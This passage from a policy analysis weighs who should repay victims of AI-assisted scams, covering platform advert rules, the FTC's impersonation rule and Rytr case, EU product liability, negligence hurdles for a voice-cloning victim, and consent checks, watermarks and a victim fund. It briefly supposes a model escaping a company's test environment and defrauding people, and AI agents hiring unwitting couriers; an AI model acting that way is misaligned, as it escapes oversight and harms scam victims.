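#### Bills and lawsuits

Senator Ruben Gallego and Representative Lou Correa's SCAM Act, as introduced, would require platforms to take reasonable steps against scam adverts, including checking who the advertisers are. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it. The bill is closer to Australia's duties than to Britain's refunds. The Consumer Federation of America supports tougher rules, and on September 30, 2026 it published a coalition's letter asking Congress to hold companies accountable when their products facilitate fraud.

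In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes has proposed the SAFE Platforms Act. It would stop platforms from recommending fraudulent content and make them enforce their own anti-fraud policies. In September 2026, the federation published a model version that other states could copy.

If a law only requires platforms to enforce their own policies, the protection it offers depends on what those policies prohibit. Reuters reported that in 2024 the Singapore police gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at the country's users. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules. The others, including adverts for fake concert tickets and jobs at well-known technology companies, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Under such a law, Meta might have been free to leave more than three-quarters of the 146 examples online.

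Governments can also sue under existing consumer protection laws. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, accusing it of knowingly profiting from scam adverts. These suits face the same dispute over Section 230, so the government has an easier case if it can show that the company misled users about its own conduct. The suits often seek penalties payable to the government, though a judgment or settlement can also set aside money for victims.

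### What platforms say against liability

Checking large advertisers is a far smaller task than checking every advert shown, which weakens platforms' argument that they carry too much material to check it all. Meta's staff estimated that users saw 15 billion high-risk scam adverts a day, but this figure counts every time an advert appears on a screen, so one advertiser can account for millions of views. Four scam campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month. Meta also concluded in an internal review that it was easier to advertise scams on its platforms than on Google, which suggests that a company of similar size could do better.

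Mistaken removals are a more serious problem. If a platform has to pay for scams but not for honest adverts it blocks, it will block too many. Its software can only estimate the chance of fraud, p. Let S be the harm done by leaving a scammer in place and H the harm done by removing an honest advertiser. Removal does more good than harm if:

p × S > (1 − p) × H

Meta's 95% threshold would be right for society only if removing an honest business did 19 times as much harm as leaving a scammer online (H = 19S). That is hard to believe when one scam advert can reach thousands of people. If the two harms were equal, the right threshold would be 50%.

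A lower threshold for removing advertisers still harms honest businesses. If a platform removed 1,000 advertisers who each had an 80% chance of being fraudulent, it would stop about 800 scammers but also shut out about 200 honest businesses, some of which may depend on that one platform for customers. Platforms can reduce that harm by suspending doubtful accounts until their owners prove their identity, and by answering appeals quickly. The law could also make platforms pay for careless removals.

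Identity checks take a larger share of a small advertiser's budget. If verification costs $10, it adds 5% to a bakery's $200 campaign and 0.05% to a $20,000 one. A platform could make the check free and recover the cost from all its advertisers in proportion to their spending. The EU limits the burden by requiring proof of authorization only from advertisers of financial services, where some of the most expensive scams occur, so a bakery would not have to provide anything. It also lets platforms use automated checks against official registers.

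Some critics object to sharing the loss at all. The think tank ECIPE called the European Parliament's plan for shared liability a misstep. One concern is that banks might take less care if they could pass the loss on to someone else. The final EU rule limits that risk because a bank can recover money from a platform only if the platform knew about the content and failed to act, and the bank still pays for every loss before that point.

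Checking adverts also can't stop scams that spread without them. Meta estimated that its users encountered 22 billion such attempts a day, more than the scam adverts they saw. Diane's five-week conversation with Daniel took place on WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that the company cannot read them. A duty to check content could not have covered that conversation unless WhatsApp gave up encryption, which also protects honest users from criminals.

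A platform can still respond to warnings about accounts. Reuters reported that scammers took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account to promote a cryptocurrency investment. She estimated that she and her friends sent more than 100 reports, but the account stayed up for over a month. A former colleague, Mike Lavery, lost C$40,000 because he thought he was talking to her. A rule that made platforms pay after ignoring a warning would fit this case well, but the EU's version would not apply because the scammers posed as a friend, not a bank.

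### Which rules put money in a victim's hands

The table compares the regimes, along with Britain's bank rule, by who pays and whether the payment goes to the victim. The last column applies each one to Diane, who saw a scam advert and sent the money herself.

| Regime | What triggers payment | Who receives the money | Diane's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, bank refunds | A covered scam payment, unless the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud | Victim, from the two banks | Nearly full refund for transfers between British accounts |
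| EU, Payment Services Regulation (not yet in force) | A scammer posed as the victim's bank | Victim, from the bank; a platform that ignored a warning repays the bank | No refund under this rule, but possibly one if a bank failed to monitor her payments |
| EU, Digital Services Act | A very large platform failed to assess or reduce risks | The public purse | Nothing |
| Australia, Scams Prevention Framework | A company failed to take reasonable steps | Victim, if AFCA awards compensation; the state, if there is a fine | Possible compensation, up to a limit |
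| Singapore, Shared Responsibility Framework | A bank or telecom company broke a listed duty in a phishing case | Victim, from one company | Nothing, because she made the payments |
| Taiwan, advertising rules | A platform broke the rules on adverts | The state, through fines; victims, if they win a claim | Possible compensation, if she proves her claim |
| United States, platforms | A platform broke its own promise or helped create the advert | Victim, if a lawsuit succeeds | Probably nothing |

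## Developer liability: duties on those who make the AI tools

The people behind "Daniel" used an AI chatbot and an AI voice-cloning program on Diane. None of the regimes described so far would make either tool's developer repay her. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a rule written for that purpose, so a victim would have to rely on general laws about negligence, defective products or deception.

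Victims of voice-cloning scams have the best case against a developer, because the product does one thing and its criminal use is obvious. Suppose a scammer copies 20 seconds of Rosa's voice from a video she posted and uploads it to a commercial cloning service, ticking a box to confirm that she agreed. Her father, Luis, then gets a call in which a voice like Rosa's, crying, says she has caused a car accident and needs $8,000 for a lawyer. Luis sends the money by bank transfer. Under US law, his bank owes him nothing because he made the payment himself.

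### The FTC's impersonation rule

Since 2024, the FTC's Impersonation Rule has banned posing as a government body or a business. According to Legal Dive, the rule lets the agency seek court-ordered remedies more quickly.

The FTC's first draft of the rule would also have covered suppliers, by banning them from providing the "means and instrumentalities" of impersonation, a phrase broad enough to include AI tools. The agency left this out of the final rule and proposed a narrower version, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). Under that version, a supplier would break the rule only if it knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use its product for illegal impersonation. The same proposal would have banned the impersonation of individuals such as Rosa. The FTC warned at the time that AI deepfakes could "turbocharge" this kind of fraud.

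Technology trade associations objected to the supplier provision, arguing that it would oblige companies to police the misuse of their products and would discourage useful inventions. The FTC had said the proposal would create no compliance costs, because the law already banned supplying the means of deception. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, disputed this. The firm and one of the trade associations did support a ban on impersonating individuals.

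In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with the supplier provision "at this time". It scheduled a hearing on the proposed ban on impersonating individuals, but it seems not to have adopted the ban, since the rule's title still mentions only government and businesses. The rule therefore probably doesn't cover a caller who poses as Rosa, although the call is still a crime. It would apply if a second caller claimed to be a police officer.

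The FTC announced in September that it is considering whether to extend the rule to platforms (FTC, 2026). Truth in Advertising's *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them* (2026) supports the idea and quotes the agency's complaint that platforms "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". The FTC asked about search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces. It did not list voice-cloning services, though a service that collects a scammer's subscription fee also profits from a risk that others bear.

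The FTC has won more than $80 million for consumers since the existing rule took effect, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026). That is far less than the $445 million that older adults reported losing to such impostors in 2024 alone, counting only losses of $100,000 or more. The rule targets impostors, so the $80 million is not evidence that developers have started to pay.

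### The Rytr case

The FTC once used its general powers against an AI supplier over what customers might do with the product. In September 2024 it brought a complaint against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools, including one that wrote consumer reviews. According to the FTC's *Rytr Order*, the agency argued that Rytr gave its customers the means to deceive people, and that selling a tool that could produce large numbers of reviews, with no regard for their accuracy, was unfair in itself. Rytr settled by agreeing to stop offering review-writing services, and the FTC approved the settlement that December over two dissents.

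One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, then became chairman, and in 2025 the FTC set the settlement aside after concluding that the complaint had not properly alleged a violation and that the settlement unduly burdened AI innovation, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. This was the agency's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which required it to review its past orders, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

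Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block*, a law firm analysis, concludes that the FTC will now hold a supplier liable only if it "knows, or has reason to know" that customers will use the product unlawfully. The abandoned 2024 proposal used almost the same words, so the disagreement is less about the standard than about what gives a company reason to know. Under the current FTC, a voice company that knows some of its customers are scammers but not which ones would probably escape liability, while one that kept an account open after ten complaints about it might not.

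Other cases against AI suppliers have concerned what the companies said about their own products. They include the FTC's actions over false promises of earnings and Texas's 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, a health-care AI company, over its accuracy claims. Such cases would help Luis only if the cloning service had misled people about its safeguards.

### Bills against scammers and bills against developers

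Two bills introduced in Congress in late 2025 target scammers. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act would raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI. The AI Scam Prevention Act would ban using AI to copy a person's voice or image with intent to defraud. Neither would give Luis anyone new to sue, and longer sentences deter few scammers in countries where American police cannot arrest them.

The AI LEAD Act, also introduced in 2025, would let people sue developers over defective AI systems, much as they can sue carmakers over defective cars. Luis would still have to persuade a court that the lack of a proper consent check was a defect.

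The NO FAKES Act would protect people's voices and likenesses and would apply to companies whose products are primarily designed to copy them without authorization. Tennessee has had a similar law since July 2024. Both measures protect the person whose voice was copied, so Rosa might have a claim, but Luis, who lost the $8,000, would not. A company with many honest customers, such as audiobook producers, could also argue that unauthorized copying is not its product's main purpose.

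### Europe's new product law leaves out lost money

Luis would face a different obstacle in the European Union. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Several of its provisions would suit a case like his:

- Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, which can include misuse.
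- They can order a company to disclose evidence.
- They can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove.
- A company cannot reduce its liability because a third party, such as a criminal, also contributed to the harm.

But the directive compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. It does not cover purely financial loss. If the call had caused Luis a recognized psychiatric illness, he could try to claim for the illness, but not for the $8,000. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

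A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, could have filled part of the gap. It would have helped claimants prove a causal link under national negligence laws, some of which allow claims for financial loss. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, after concluding that the EU's governments and Parliament were unlikely to agree. Victims of AI-assisted scams can still bring negligence claims in national courts, but without the directive's help.

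India's law has the same gap. In *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found that the Consumer Protection Act is probably broad enough to cover AI developers. However, the act excludes economic loss from its definition of harm and does not cover free services. Kumar and colleagues knew of no consumer case about AI in the Indian courts.

The EU's AI Act regulates voice cloning more directly. Developers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one, though the scammer who called Luis would ignore that duty. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2026, although the Commission had proposed giving generators already on sale until February 2027 to add the marks. A company that doesn't comply can be fined, and the fine goes to the state.

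### What Luis would have to prove

If Luis sued the cloning company for negligence in an American court, he would first have to find out which company to sue, with only his memory of a phone call to go on. Investigators have traced a cloned voice before. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in a copy of President Biden's voice, and the voice-security company Pindrop linked the recording to software from ElevenLabs. The federal communications regulator fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and the phone company that carried them paid $1 million, but ElevenLabs paid no fine. Those calls left analysts plenty of recordings to study, but a single private call usually leaves none.

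Even a recording may not be traceable if the scammer used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. No company holds an account record or a log of what the scammer generated, and nobody could have noticed the misuse and stopped it.

If Luis did identify the company, he would then have to show that it owed him a duty of care. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the standard American summary of this area of law, under which people must take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. But Luis lost only money and was never the company's customer, and American courts are reluctant to let strangers sue each other over purely financial losses. A defective-product claim might not help either, because the standard summary of product law mainly covers physical goods.

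Foreseeability is the strongest part of his case. The FTC publicly warned about deepfake impersonation in 2024, and voice companies ban impersonation in their terms of service, which shows they expected it. The company could reply that a criminal chose to commit the fraud. Courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the causal link between a careless act and the harm, but they make exceptions when the act was careless because it risked that very crime. Leaving someone else's door unlocked is a common example.

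Mukherjee and Chang note that a developer may also invoke a 1984 Supreme Court ruling about video recorders. The Court held that Sony was not liable for customers who copied films illegally, because its machines had substantial lawful uses. The case concerned copyright, but a cloning company could ask a court to apply the same reasoning to fraud.

Luis would then have to show that the company was careless or its product defective. He could point to competitors that ask for more than a ticked box. Kumar and colleagues see a useful model in a 2026 California case in which a jury examined the design of social media platforms and held Meta and Google liable for harming a young user's mental health. According to press reports, both companies planned to appeal.

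Causation may be even harder to prove. The company could argue that the scammer would have used another tool if its own had refused. It could also argue that Luis would have paid anyway, since criminals were posing as relatives in trouble long before voice cloning, using bad phone lines and crying to disguise their voices. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners usually accept a clone as the real person, but they did not test how often a frightened father would accept a human impostor.

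Only the loss itself is easy to prove, because Luis has a bank statement.

He must overcome all of these obstacles to win. Suppose, using invented percentages, that he has a 30% chance of identifying the company, then a 40% chance of establishing a duty, and then a 50% chance each of proving carelessness and causation. His overall chance is 3%, so his $8,000 claim is worth about $240 before legal costs. No lawyer would take the case even if his chance were several times higher. A state attorney general with evidence of many scams run through one service would have a better chance, since the size of any one victim's loss would matter less.

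### When the AI makes the call

The human scammer gave every instruction in Luis's case. Mukherjee and Chang are more concerned with AI agents that pursue a goal on their own, because the user may give only a vague order and the developer may not foresee what the agent does. They propose that courts map the links between everyone involved and use the system's safety design as evidence of how much care its developer took. This could help a court divide the blame once it has the system's records, but it would not help Luis find out whose system called him.

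Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks through online job sites. If an agent sends a courier to collect cash from a scam victim, the courier may know nothing about the scam and the agent's user may be anonymous, which could leave nobody to convict. Krook proposes criminal offenses that would hold developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. These might make developers more careful, but a criminal fine, like a regulator's, normally goes to the state rather than to the victim.

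### Should foreseeable misuse be enough?

The argument for making developers liable comes from the economic theory of accidents. The scammer will never pay, while the developer profits from every subscription and can change the product. If the law leaves the loss with Luis, the developer has less reason to pay for safeguards.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues in detail against making developers pay when customers misuse their products. Ball, who later helped draft the AI Action Plan that led to the Rytr reversal, accepts that developers should be liable for their own failures, for example if a model escaped from a company's test environment and began defrauding people.

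Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A phone company is not liable to the thousands of people a fraudster cheats by phone, because the technology has so many uses that lawmakers have preferred to deal with its abuse through regulation. Ball also argues that foreseeability sets no useful limit on liability for AI. People use intelligence in everything they do, so a company that sells it could foresee almost any harm. In Ball's parable, a person who sells water that gives apes human intelligence would be liable for everything the apes ever did with that intelligence.

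The parable fits a general chatbot much better than a voice-cloning service, whose likely abuses are few enough to list. Foreseeability is also only part of negligence, because the Learned Hand test weighs the cost of a precaution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cloned voice in 1,000 goes into a scam that takes $5,000, an expected loss of $5 per voice. A consent check that costs $1 and stops half of these scams saves $2.50, so skipping it is negligent. If one chatbot conversation in ten million contributes to a $5,000 scam, the expected loss is a twentieth of a cent. Paying a person to review each conversation would cost far more than that, so the developer is not negligent for not doing it.

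The comparison with telephone companies supports Ball's argument less than he suggests. American phone companies have duties to fight illegal calls, and Singaporean ones must repay some phishing victims. Ball acknowledges that industries protected from lawsuits in this way are often heavily regulated. AI developers have few comparable duties concerning fraud, so protecting them now would give them the phone companies' immunity without most of the regulation that came with it.

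Some of Ball's practical objections are harder to answer. Victims tend to sue whichever company has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. An American victim would find it easiest to sue Anthropic, even if the startup had been the careless one. The developer of an open-weight model would also be at a permanent disadvantage, because a company that keeps control of its model can always take more precautions. In Ball's view, this would amount to strict liability for open models.

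The economic case is also weaker because scammers can switch tools. If four out of five scammers stopped by the consent check then clone the voice elsewhere, the $1 check prevents only 50 cents of losses. Holding one company liable would then cost more than it saves, unless similar rules bind most of its competitors.

Ball would replace these lawsuits with a voluntary system. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A certified developer could not be sued over customers' misuse unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A private body could require consent checks much sooner than a court could rule on them, and could tighten the standard as scammers adapted. But if the company that cloned Rosa's voice had a certificate, Luis would almost certainly get nothing, so the system would reduce his loss only if the audits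 prevented the scam.

### Consent checks and identity checks

Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in early 2025. Four of them (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) let the testers clone a voice from publicly available audio without any technical check that the speaker had agreed. Descript and Resemble AI made this harder. Descript, for instance, asked for a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement. That would stop a scammer who had only Rosa's video, unless another cloning tool could produce the statement in her voice.

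The market has changed since then. Meta bought the company behind PlayHT later in 2025, and people can now download capable voice models that have no consent checks. Commercial services may still offer scammers better quality, since players in Müller and Choong's listening game found commercial fakes harder to spot. If scammers who failed a consent check had to use a worse voice, some victims might notice the fake.

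No published evidence shows how many scams consent checks prevent. A voice company could find out by introducing a stricter check in a few countries at a time and comparing abuse reports before and after. It would also need to learn whether the scammers it turned away had gone to a competitor, which its own records would not show.

Identity checks on customers would mainly help after a scam. Four of the six companies in the Consumer Reports test let people open an account with little more than a name or an email address. If a company had verified its customers, the police might be able to trace the person who cloned Rosa's voice. Professional criminals can get around identity checks with stolen or synthetic identities, so they would probably deter beginners more than organized groups. No figures show that identity checks affect losses either.

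### Watermarks, bans and shared warnings

A watermark is a signal hidden in AI-generated audio that software can detect but people cannot hear. It would have protected Luis only if his phone or his phone company had checked the call for one, and if the signal had survived compression on the line. Anyone running an open-weight model may be able to switch the watermark off. A missing watermark therefore does not prove that a caller is human, and people who rely on the check could trust an unmarked clone more than they otherwise would.

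Watermarks could be more useful as evidence. If each company used a different mark, a recording of the call would show Luis which company to sue, and identifying that company is the first obstacle in his case. The EU's marking duty may make this possible for some products, but it is too recent to have produced evidence about scams.

Account bans interrupt scams already under way, but OpenAI could not say how much money its ban on the Cambodian network saved. A banned group can open new accounts or switch to a model that refuses fewer requests. Bans are probably most disruptive to groups whose daily work depends on one product.

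Bans could be more effective if companies shared warnings with each other. OpenAI found the Cambodian network through a lead from WhatsApp. If it had also passed the network's details to banks, the banks could have looked for payments to the same people. Of all these safeguards, sharing warnings has the best chance of raising the cost of collecting money. But the evidence consists of individual cases, and nobody has published a comparison of losses with and without such sharing.

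Liability could discourage developers from investigating misuse. Under a rule that holds a developer responsible once it "knows, or has reason to know" of misuse, every internal investigation creates evidence that a victim's lawyer could use. A company that never looks for scammers knows less and might be safer in court, as the credit union in the Studco case was. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting companies that investigate promptly and share what they find, and by treating a failure to look as carelessness.

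### A fund for victims

A compensation fund would spare victims having to prove which company was at fault. Ball cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money from American tort cases, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. In the federal program for people injured by vaccines, about 85% reaches the victims. Ball uses this comparison to criticize lawsuits and does not propose a fund for scam victims.

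People reported losing $893 million in 2025 in complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI. A fund as efficient as the federal vaccine injury compensation program would need about $1.05 billion to repay that amount. Delivering it through lawsuits would cost about $1.8 billion. A levy on AI developers could pay for the fund, as a tax on each dose pays for the vaccine program.

Deciding who qualifies would be much harder than for vaccines. A patient has a medical record of the injection, but few scam victims can show that AI was involved. If the fund required proof, it would turn away people like Luis. If it accepted every scam victim, developers would pay for many scams that didn't involve their products, and the bill could approach Gallup's estimate of $68 billion a year.

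The levy would also have to reward careful developers. A flat charge would cost a company the same whether or not it checked for consent. Charging more to companies whose products appear in more investigations would penalize those that find and report abuse, and would miss open-weight models that nobody monitors. Regulators could instead base the charge on independent tests, such as one measuring how often a tester can clone a stranger's voice without permission.
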